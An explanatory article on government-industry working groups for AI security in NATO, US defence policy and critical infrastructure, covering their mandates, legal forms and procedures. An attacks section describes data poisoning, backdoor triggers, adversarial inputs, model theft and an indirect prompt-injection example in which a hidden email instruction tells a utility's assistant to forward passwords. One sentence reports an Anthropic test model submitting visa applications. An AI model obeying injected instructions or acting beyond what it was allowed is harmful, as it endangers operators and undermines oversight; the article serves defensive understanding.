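# Government-industry working groups on AI security in NATO, defence and critical infrastructure

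## What these working groups are and what they mean by AI security

A government-industry working group on AI security is a body of named officials and company staff that produces advice, guidance, standards or shared information. AI security here covers both protecting artificial intelligence from attackers and protecting everything else from attackers who use it. Some groups are permanent, while others dissolve after one report. They serve NATO (the military alliance of 32 North American and European states), national governments, the European Union's defence agency or the companies themselves. Their work ranges from military drones to critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and transport.

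Hardly any of these groups have binding authority. They matter because those who do, such as a ministry's buyers or a water utility's managers, often lack the knowledge to write their own rules for AI and adopt a group's instead.

### Why governments bring companies in

The most obvious reason is that companies build the technology. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO recognised "the leading role of the civil private sector and academia" in AI and promised regular high-level dialogues with technology firms. The dependence has since become much more concrete. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

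Companies also run much of the infrastructure that needs protecting, and governments have less authority over them than over their own offices. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue binding directives for civilian federal computers. For "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", the same paragraph of the order provides only for easier access to security tools and services.

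Evidence is also a problem, because officials without access to a new model know its abilities only at second hand. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations, and that in June it expanded access to about 200. Trump's order therefore sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly states that this arrangement is not to be read as a licensing requirement.

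Cooperation is also a political choice. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president spoke in September of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The word "voluntary" needs some care, though, because the companies know that officials have other ways to influence them. Before the end of the summer, the White House had imposed an export-control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Egypt Independent, 2026).

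### Security and safety on one drone

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Suppose a patrol drone watches the approaches to a naval harbour using an image classifier, a program that sorts what the camera records into categories such as fishing boat, cargo ship and military vessel. The classifier learned these categories from thousands of labelled photographs, all taken on a test range in summer. On a foggy November morning, it labels an approaching hostile boat "fishing boat", and the drone flies on. This is a safety failure because nobody tampered with the system, and failures of this kind are likely. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for commanders from the Joint Air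 Power Competence Centre in Germany, warns that many military models learn from peacetime or test-range data because secrecy rules make it hard to pool material from real operations.

Now suppose the weather is clear, and the launch's crew have painted a pattern on the deck that they know will produce the label "fishing boat". The mistake and the damage are the same, but this time the mistake is also a security failure, because an adversary caused it.

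The cause matters even if the launch gets through either way, because a defence against accidents may not stop an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with an analogy from message transmission. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise on the line has garbled it. But someone who alters the message deliberately can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The harbour drone poses the same problem. Ten thousand photographs of boats in fog would help it with the weather but might do nothing about the paint, because an attacker looks for whatever the tests missed.

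Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, while security concerns resilience against deliberate attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. That definition of security is too narrow for the groups described here, because several of them exist largely in response to criminals who use AI to break into ordinary servers, such as a bank's, without attacking any AI system.

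Officials also use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the responsible minister, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of the same year put malicious use under "safety". In *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts told Axios that a narrow security framing could leave out ethical concerns such as bias. An example would be a camera at a barracks gate that misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others. The list of harms in a group's mandate is therefore a better guide to its work than the word in its title.

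Working groups also benefit from having both kinds of specialist because fixing one problem can worsen another. Lin and colleagues describe two such tensions. Making a model easier for engineers to inspect for faults may also help attackers find its weaknesses, and training a model heavily to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A group made up only of security specialists could easily recommend a harbour drone that resists paint-based attacks but performs worse in ordinary daylight.

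### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains a useful catalogue of attacks on AI systems themselves.

Data poisoning takes place during training. The attacker adds false examples to the training data or alters existing ones. For example, a power company might train a monitoring program on a month of its own network traffic to teach it what normal traffic looks like. If an intruder already inside the network sends small, regular bursts of data throughout that month, the finished program raises no alarm at such bursts. Vassilev and colleagues trace the technique to attacks on worm-detection software in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. In a variant called backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger. If the drone's training photographs include boats with an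 orange square on the roof, all labelled "fishing boat", the classifier may pass every ordinary test and fail only when a boat with an orange square appears.

Adversarial inputs come later, once the model is in use. The attacker changes what goes into the model rather than the model itself, often too slightly for a person to notice. The painted deck is one example. Researchers have also got image classifiers to take stop signs for speed-limit signs and have caused self-driving cars to swerve into the oncoming lane. An attacker with full knowledge of the model is best placed to find an effective alteration. An attacker with no inside knowledge can still send the model many inputs and learn from the answers, and Vassilev and colleagues regard such "black-box" attacks as the most practical kind.

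Model theft can mean copying the file that holds a model's learned parameters. It can also mean model extraction, which is querying a model repeatedly to infer how it works from its answers. A company loses its investment when its model is stolen, but a navy may lose more, because an adversary who recovers the classifier from a downed drone can test paint schemes against it until they find one it fails to recognise.

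Prompt injection affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive both their instructions and the material they process as text, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction. Sometimes the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce malicious code despite its safety filters. In the indirect version, the attacker hides the instruction in material the model will process for someone else. For example, a water utility might use an AI assistant to summarise e-mails from maintenance contractors, and one e-mail might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the passwords for the pumping stations. An assistant that can only write summaries will produce a strange summary, but one that can also send e-mail may send the passwords. The second case is the one to plan for, because companies increasingly let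 language models browse the web and run commands.

An attacker can direct a capable AI model at ordinary software, such as the program that schedules a hospital's operating theatres, to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it. In July 2026 a senior White House official described this new capability to reporters as "vulnerability discovery at a scale … that we have not seen before". Defenders can run the same search, so they are in a race to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Some AI companies have held back their strongest models to give key partners time to make repairs. Repair is often the slow part, because much of the world's software rests on open-source code, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain without the money or time to secure it.

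Attackers can also use AI for plain deception. Chochtoulas and colleagues describe cloned voices of commanders asking for last-minute changes to troop movements, and fraudulent e-mails with the right call signs.

No attack on AI models has a guaranteed defence. Cryptographers can prove that certain codes are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, so defenders adopt measures that seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. This is the best argument for groups that keep meeting, because guidance on AI security goes out of date and someone has to notice when it does.

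### How NATO decides

NATO takes every decision by consensus. According to its own account of the rule, its members, the Allies, consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, rather than voting. The practice dates from the alliance's creation in 1949, although the founding treaty does not directly mention it, as Traugutt (2016) notes in *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?* The North Atlantic Council, NATO's top body, has set up a large network of committees, some with working groups of their own. NATO's *Committees* states that consensus applies down to "the most obscure working group", so a single determined Ally can hold up a text at any level. Consensus also makes the North Atlantic Council a poor place to start an argument. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank in Washington, finds that Allies settle most matters before they reach the North Atlantic Council,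 and that NATO's own civil servants, the International Staff, take the lead in drafting and circulating proposals. Companies have no part in the consensus, and NATO cannot regulate them. The commitments in its AI strategy apply to NATO and the Allies, and affect a firm only when a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract.

### What the groups produce, and who convenes them

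The harbour drone also shows how the groups' products differ. A principle states an aim. NATO has six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI (lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation). Under the reliability principle, the drone should be safe, secure and robust in its defined use. Guidance gives advice on how to achieve that aim, for instance by testing the classifier in fog and against painted decks. A standard is exact enough for an outsider to check, and might specify the number of test images, the test conditions and the maximum error rate. An exercise is a rehearsal. Many are tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident and may discover that nobody knows who has the authority to ground the drones. Shared data means reports of real attacks and flaws, which quickly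 become less useful if they arrive late.

The groups themselves fall into four kinds, according to who convenes them and what they may decide.

NATO's advisory bodies are part of its committee system and make recommendations that the Allies can decline. The NATO Industrial Advisory Group brings in senior industrialists, and the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board works to put the six principles into practice.

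In government-convened groups, a government sets the task and invites the companies. These groups can settle working priorities, such as which flaws to repair first. Trump's June order created one, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House calls Gold Eagle. Its job is to stop AI developers and infrastructure operators from scanning for the same flaws twice, to confirm the flaws they find and to coordinate repairs. At the launch in July, the White House declined to name the companies involved. CISA's older partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is also government-convened.

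A newer and more unusual case is the Super Intelligence Force, a US task force that Trump announced in October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He did not specify its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Officials lead the task force and consult companies, and it has 120 days from mid-October to produce answers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Its work therefore extends well into AI safety. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency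 the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

Company-led forums choose their own members and subjects. The main ones here are the Frontier Model Forum, for developers of the most capable models, and the Coalition for Secure AI.

Expert groups write standards or guidelines and decide little beyond the wording, though that wording can come into wide use. Company staff sometimes help write these documents. An employee of the network-equipment maker Cisco co-wrote NIST's catalogue of attacks with government and university researchers, and an Airbus employee co-wrote the JAPCC handbook with three others. Other expert groups have written a European Defence Agency guideline on military AI and advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

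| Group | Kind | Convener | Members | Main output | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Industrial Advisory Group | Alliance advisory body | Conference of National Armaments Directors, NATO's senior armaments committee | Senior industrialists, in national delegations | Advice and studies | None; the Conference may decline the advice |
| Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Alliance advisory body | NATO | Representatives of the Allies | Practical tools for applying the six principles | None on companies; Allies decide what to adopt |
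| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (Gold Eagle) | Government-convened | US Treasury, in consultation with other agencies | Agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators | Shared data on flaws; coordinated repairs | Voluntary |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Government-convened | CISA | Companies and foreign agencies | Joint plans, shared data | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Government-convened | US president | Officials, who consult AI developers | Answers on AI policy within 120 days | Unspecified at its announcement |
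| Frontier Model Forum | Company-led forum | AI companies | Developers of frontier models | Technical papers, shared data | Only what members agree among themselves |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Company-led forum | Technology companies, under the standards body OASIS Open | Companies and outside contributors | Guidance and tools | Voluntary |
| European Defence Agency's group on trustworthy AI | Expert group | European Defence Agency | Officials, company staff, researchers | Guideline on military AI | None; ministries may adopt it |
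| Authors of NIST's catalogue of attacks | Expert group | NIST | Staff of NIST, the UK AI Security Institute, a university and Cisco | Common terms; guidance on defences | Voluntary |
| Authors of the operational technology guidance | Expert group | CISA and its Australian counterpart | National cybersecurity agencies | Guidance for infrastructure operators | Voluntary |

A guideline that is voluntary when published may not remain voluntary in practice. A defence ministry can copy it into a call for tenders, and a company that wants the contract then has to comply. After an accident at a utility, a regulator can cite it when asking the utility why its engineers did less than the experts advised.

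## Setting up a group and choosing its mandate, chair and legal form

Before a working group first meets, its founders decide who commissions its work, who chairs it, whether company staff are members or only give evidence, whether outsiders may observe its meetings, and when a report is due. These choices are hard to undo once companies have sent their people and drafts are circulating. In the United States, they also determine which laws the group has to follow.

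### Who gives the order, and who takes the chair

A legislature, a head of government or a single ministry can create a group. A statutory mandate survives a change of minister and usually comes with money and a reporting date, but legislators may need months to agree on one. A president can act in days. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after a White House lunch for technology executives. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It depends on whatever powers its members hold in their own agencies, and a later president could abolish it just as quickly. A ministry acting alone usually knows the subject best, but other ministries are free to ignore the result.

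Some groups are set up without a government mandate. In March 2026 the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker Nvidia named the members of a task force on AI and work. Its four co-chairs are SCSP's president, a co-founder of Nvidia and two US senators (SCSP, 2026). The senators give the group standing in Washington, but no official has to reply to its report.

The chair usually sets the agenda and has final say over drafts. An official in the chair can bring in other agencies and make sure somebody in government reads the result. A chair from a company understands the technology and can persuade competitors to attend, but readers will question any recommendation to buy more of what the chair's industry sells. A shared chair is a reasonable compromise. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the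 White House's panel of outside experts, then had three co-chairs: the president's science adviser and two university scientists.

### Seats for companies, open doors and deadlines

Suppose a navy wants a group to write the test for its harbour drones. If the drones' manufacturer is a member, its engineers can warn early that a test is impractical and share records of past failures, but they will also help set the pass mark for their own product. If the navy only consults the manufacturer, officials keep the decision but depend on what the company chooses to tell them, and they may not know what else to ask. The group can also let company staff help draft the test but exclude them from the decision on the pass mark.

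Membership probably also affects which subjects a committee takes up. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) lists members from companies, universities, non-profits and civil society, and the committee's recommendations included public reporting on the government's high-risk uses of AI. The earlier NSTC Select Committee consisted only of federal officials, although the White House announced it at a summit attended by Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Vanian, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, 2018). The NSTC's *Charter of the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* gave its purpose as making federal AI research more effective and productive. The two committees had different mandates, so membership can't fully explain why their subjects differed, but a committee of research managers is unlikely to raise public reporting unprompted.

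Open meetings let people outside the group object before a text is final. In April 2024, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology livestreamed its discussion of a report on AI in research before approving it. But a water utility won't disclose an unrepaired flaw in its pumps at a public meeting, and officials can't discuss intelligence at one. Most security groups therefore need some closed sessions, though they can still publish their membership, agendas and final recommendations.

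A short deadline suits a group that must choose between known options. It is riskier when the group must first establish the facts, because members in a hurry use whatever figures already exist, and on advanced AI those figures often come from the developers. An interim report helps because outsiders can correct it. The task force that planned a national AI research resource for the United States had members from government, companies and universities, according to OODA Loop's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure*. Futurum Group's *U.S. Government Launches National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* gives the task force's deadlines as May 2022 for an interim report and November 2022 for the final one. The final report came out in January 2023, two months late and about 19 months after the task force began.

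### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's task force has 120 days to cover a much broader subject. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

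*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, whom it describes as the former AI czar. Everyone else on these lists holds a senior government post. It is unclear whether Sacks does, and his status has legal consequences.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Its report is to set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. Clayton added a condition when he told the Wall Street Journal that the group would do this while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). This settles part of the answer in advance, because members who concluded that some models needed a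 licence would have to argue against their own instructions. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Companies have no seats on the task force, but Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. That promise is weaker than a formal procedure, such as a public call for evidence with published replies, which would let readers check whether a consumer group got the same hearing as an AI company.

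People from industry can also take part in the task force's work through the president's science council, which the task force has asked to write its report on AI risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) allows the council up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) observes that the council's newest members appear more narrowly focused on developing technology than their predecessors. Sacks was to be one of the council's two co-chairs. If he kept that post, he helps lead the council that writes the report and also belongs to the task force that receives it.

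The task force also does more than write a report. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that heads of AI companies signed in September, and Michael is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents. Stan reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force has no statutory powers to punish late notification, so it relies on the agencies behind it to enforce this warning. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate and sue companies under consumer-protection law.

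The main criticism is still the absence of CISA, which Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement. The experts Geller later consulted have a strong point about infrastructure operators, because it is CISA's job to work with water companies and hospitals on security, and critical infrastructure is one of the three areas in the risk report.

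CISA's staff shortage was a reason to send its few remaining specialists to fewer meetings, but it doesn't explain leaving them out of a study of infrastructure. Only four months earlier, Trump had given the agency a part in a closely related task. The White House could argue that Cairncross covers cybersecurity and that CISA was in no condition to take on more. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce and cut back its help to operators. It had only an acting director, and the Senate scheduled a hearing for Trump's nominee, an executive from the software company Palantir, for 19 November.

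### Early access to models under Executive Order 14409

That task is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI and security. It shows how the wording of a mandate can divide power between officials and companies even where everything is voluntary.

The section gives the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build two things. War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, and Homeland Security acts through CISA. The first thing they must build is a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well an AI model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA.

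The second item is a voluntary framework, which the departments design with AI developers. A company that suspects the model it is training can break into industrial control systems, for example, may ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If the government says it does, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The company and the government then choose those partners together. A power company on the list could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before the model reaches a wider public.

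The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, and the Federal Register text sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. The power company might therefore have a month for repairs or only two days. Drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

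Outsiders can't tell whether a secret threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to rival companies. But publishing the tests could let developers train for them and show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to share them. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

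Developers have good reasons to want a say in choosing trusted partners. They know which organisations have the staff to use a powerful model safely, and a careless partner could leak it. But this influence could also let a developer favour its best customers. A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for the choice, and advises infrastructure companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. The rural hospitals and local utilities that the order elsewhere promises to help probably can't follow this advice, though a large bank easily can.

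The order's bar on licensing also covers mandatory preclearance and permits, but it applies only to the section of the order that contains it. It does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that the White House had used against Anthropic. A&O Shearman expects companies may find the framework close to compulsory in practice, because staying out could bring national-security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

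The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. The order doesn't require the departments to publish the framework or name the models they designate, so outsiders could easily think the deadline was missed even if the arrangement is working. Three other steps were public: the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in July (under section 2 of the order), the companies' accord in September and the task force in October. None of them provides the missing criteria for trusted partners.

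### When US law requires balance and open records

Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, officials who ask a group of outsiders for joint advice can turn the group into an official advisory committee, whatever its name. Officials who design a framework with AI developers therefore have to be careful about how they meet with them.

The act applies when Congress, the president or an agency sets up a group to advise the president or an agency, or when the president or an agency uses an existing group for advice. Such a committee must file a charter before it meets, and its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. A federal officer approves each agenda and may end a meeting. The public can attend meetings and read the committee's papers, but the committee may close sessions that deal with classified information or trade secrets. A committee normally expires after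 two years unless renewed.

The balance rule would be a reason for a group on AI security to seat a hospital's network manager or a security researcher alongside the AI developers. The rule is also the weakest part of the act, because judges have disagreed about whether a court can enforce it. The duty to open meetings and records is much easier to enforce, because a judge can see whether an agency has complied.

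Agencies have several lawful ways to stay outside the act. The simplest is to appoint only full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court broadened this option in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. It held that people from outside government count as members only if they have a vote or a veto, even if they attend meetings and influence the discussion. A task force made up only of officials can therefore hear from AI companies every week and keep its papers closed to the public.

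Under the government's rules, an agency may also meet with several companies together, provided it asks each for its own opinion and doesn't seek a joint recommendation. It may set up a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee instead of to the agency, and then normally only the parent has to meet in public. The act also doesn't cover groups whose work is mainly operational, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Congress has exempted some bodies, and the director of national intelligence can exempt a committee of that office on national-security grounds.

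Sacks's status matters under these rules. If he is a private citizen with a vote on the Super Intelligence Force, the task force no longer consists wholly of federal employees. A temporary government adviser who works a limited number of days a year would raise much the same problem. If Sacks attends without voting, the 2005 ruling probably protects the task force. The science council has no such protection, because its outside members give joint advice to the president. The council's work on the risk report may therefore produce more public records than the task force does.

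### The commission that had to open its meetings

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shows the risk of leaving a group's legal form unclear. Congress created it in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. These companies had a large share of the seats on a body whose advice could affect billions of dollars of government spending.

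The commission began work in March 2019 and met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit group, asked for the commission's records and then sued. In December 2019 a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was a government agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's documents. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden rejected this argument and held that the commission was subject to both the Freedom of Information Act and the law on advisory committees.

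The commission held its first public meeting the following month, after it had worked for more than a year and published an interim report. Its final report appeared in March 2021, so the ruling gave the public about eight months to watch and comment. The ruling did not change the commission's membership. A founder who wants outside scrutiny to affect a group's advice has to arrange it at the start, because a lawsuit will usually come too late.

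### A legal shelter for infrastructure companies

Some groups needed to meet in private, so in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council under a law that lets the department exempt its committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The council was more a legal framework for many meetings than a single committee. In each sector, such as electricity or water, companies had one coordinating council and the responsible government agencies had another. When the two met under this framework, they could agree on joint advice in private.

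The exemption allowed companies and officials to agree on advice in private. For example, if three power companies discover the same weakness in a control program, they need to tell the government and agree on what every other operator should do. An open meeting would also reveal the weakness to anyone who wanted to cut the power. Without an exemption, officials can still hear from each company separately, but they cannot ask the group for a joint recommendation, which is usually the most useful thing to ask for.

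The department ended the council in March 2025. The companies' sector councils survived because the government had never owned them, but their joint meetings with officials lost the exemption. This gave company lawyers reason to advise silence in meetings where staff had previously spoken freely. By early 2026 the department was planning a successor called ANCHOR (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience). Even a good replacement has to regain the trust of people who have learned that a minister can remove their legal protection at short notice. Founders who expect companies to share dangerous information should prefer protection written into law, or at least promise to give notice before ending it.

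### Britain's research partnership

The British government avoided most of these questions by founding a different kind of body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It announced the laboratory in November 2024, at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London, with £8.22 million of initial public money. The partners include government departments, the intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government also invited companies to contribute money and expertise.

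A research partnership is a better choice than an advisory group when nobody yet knows which defences work, because its laboratory pays people to find out. To learn whether painted decks are a serious threat to harbour drones, a laboratory can paint a deck and photograph it, whereas members of an advisory group might spend six meetings arguing from experience. The researchers also don't need to agree on a recommendation, and officials gain staff who understand the findings.

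A laboratory is a poor choice when the evidence exists and the difficulty is getting operators to act on it. For example, a water company without a security team gains little from another paper on data poisoning. Companies can also influence a laboratory through the projects they help fund and the models and data they agree to lend. The founders should therefore decide early who picks the research questions, and whether a company that lends a model may delay publication of flaws found in it.

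### Signs of a badly founded group

Most mistakes in founding a group are visible in its charter and list of members. Founders can test a mandate by writing down the most unwelcome conclusion the evidence might support and checking whether the mandate permits it. For example, the navy's group might conclude that the drone should not fly in fog at all, but it couldn't deliver that finding if it may only recommend improvements to the drone.

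A charter should name an official who must reply to each recommendation by a certain date and give reasons for any refusal. Without this requirement, a minister can ignore the recommendations.

Comparing the list of members with a list of the people who would carry out the advice can show who is missing. A group on hospital security with four AI developers and no hospital is likely to recommend tools that hospitals can't afford to run. The missing members may also be inside government, as with CISA.

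It also matters who decides what to measure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the big AI companies, if left alone, to measure whether a model can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Security officials would rather know whether it can produce classified insights, and civil society groups whether it leaks personal data. Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory and a public-interest organisation bring these concerns to the companies. If the companies reject their advice, outside groups could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer. A small non-profit may benefit more from the right to object publicly than from a seat, since it would lose most votes.

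The last sign is that a large company offers a lawyer or an engineer to write the group's drafts. This is easy to miss because it looks generous, and a group without staff or a budget needs the help. The other members then spend their time correcting the company's text, and few of them will notice what it leaves out. If a founder can pay for only one thing, it should be an independent secretary.

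## How industry advice reaches NATO's decisions

The NATO Industrial Advisory Group (NIAG) advises the Conference of National Armaments Directors (CNAD), the committee of national officials in charge of buying weapons, which reports to the North Atlantic Council. NIAG's secretary comes from NATO's International Staff, but company employees write its studies. A company engineer's recommendation has to satisfy competitors from other countries, the military experts who asked for the study and finally the Allies' governments before it can change anything.

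### Who speaks for industry

NIAG has existed since 1968. Priem (2022), in *NATO Industrial Advisory Group (NIAG) Generic Briefing*, says it represents more than 5,000 companies, 80% of them small or medium-sized. Rudy Priem chaired the group at the time and worked for the arms manufacturer Raytheon Technologies.

Companies take part in the NATO Industrial Advisory Group (NIAG) through national delegations. By 2022 more than 20 countries had appointed a head of delegation. Most ran their country's defence industry association. The others worked for a defence company but were supposed to represent their country's whole industry at NIAG. According to a NIAG leaflet from around 2015, each delegation may send up to four people to the three plenary meetings held each year.

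Priem says that NIAG gives NATO industrial knowledge and does not lobby for individual companies. The leaflet, however, lists "influencing system requirements development" among the benefits for industry. Both can be true, because a company can gain from a requirement without mentioning its own product. If a study concludes that harbour drones need infrared cameras, for example, firms that already make such cameras have an advantage.

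Studies are NIAG's main product. Priem counts more than 270 since 1972, and NATO (2018) counted more than 200 in the group's fiftieth year. Raffaele Esposito, then NIAG's chairman, said in an interview from about 2009, AFCEA's *Industry Looks To Aid NATO*, that the group usually produced about ten a year.

### How a study starts

The NATO Industrial Advisory Group's nine-step guide, *NIAG 'Technical' Studies* (2006), gives the fullest public account of the procedure. It is old, but a notice announcing a study in 2019 follows much the same sequence.

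Several navies might want to know how to protect the harbour drone's classifier against painted decks. A manufacturer that wants NATO to study the problem needs a sponsor, usually a specialist military group under one of the CNAD's armaments groups for land, air or sea. The sponsor fills in a form explaining why NATO needs the study, why industry has to contribute and what should follow from the report. NIAG sees the draft list of studies in April, so its delegations can say early which ones companies would support. Sponsors must submit their proposals by mid-June. In July the package goes to the CNAD for approval and to the committee that manages NATO's civil budget. The committee releases the money in December for the following year.

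The sponsor then writes a detailed request. NIAG's secretary sends it to the national delegations, and they distribute it to the companies they consider appropriate. Interested companies nominate experts through their delegation.

These experts first meet for one day at NATO headquarters in Brussels, as an exploratory group chaired by NIAG's vice-chairman. The sponsor explains what the military wants, and the experts then set the study's objectives and deliverables. Companies probably have the most influence at this point. For example, the navies may have asked for a test that every drone must pass, and the experts may reply that no test can cover every pattern of paint and offer a list of design measures instead. That could be sound advice, or it could spare the manufacturers a test their drones would fail. The sponsor should therefore send somebody who understands image classifiers well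 enough to tell the difference.

If the experts agree the study is worth doing, they form a study group and choose a chair, a deputy and a rapporteur, who keeps the records. All three are volunteers from companies. The countries' representatives at the CNAD then take about three weeks to approve the final proposal. At the kick-off meeting, roughly a month after the exploratory one, the rapporteur draws up the official list of participating companies, and each company receives a contract covering the timetable, payment, security and property rights.

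### Who pays for the work

A study normally lasts a year and involves about five meetings. NATO pays a contribution to each expert's employer. In 2006 the rate was €371.84 a day. For each meeting, NATO paid for twice the number of meeting days, plus one day of travel, or two if the expert had to cross the Atlantic. For five two-day meetings, a European company therefore received about €9,300 per expert.

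That sum would have covered only a few weeks of a good engineer's time, and NATO did not pay expenses for the exploratory meeting. Esposito said that NIAG had an annual budget of about €2.5 million and that industry put in about three times as much. A large manufacturer can justify spending its own money to learn early what NATO intends to buy, but a company with a dozen employees may be unable to spare its only specialist in attacks on classifiers.

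The group's members are often competitors, which makes some questions hard to discuss. Former chairs of study groups advised their successors not to ask for detailed prices. They suggested estimating working hours and materials instead and, for software, the number of lines of code, so that the sponsor could judge whether the hours were realistic. They also told members to be prepared to reach a consensus. Consensus helps prevent one company from steering the report towards its own product, but it may also remove a finding that embarrasses several members.

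The sponsor appoints a small "quick reaction team" to answer the group's questions and watch its progress. If the navies' team attends the meetings, it can object as soon as the study shifts from painted decks to something the companies find easier. Otherwise, the navies may discover the change only when they receive the final report.

### What happens to the report

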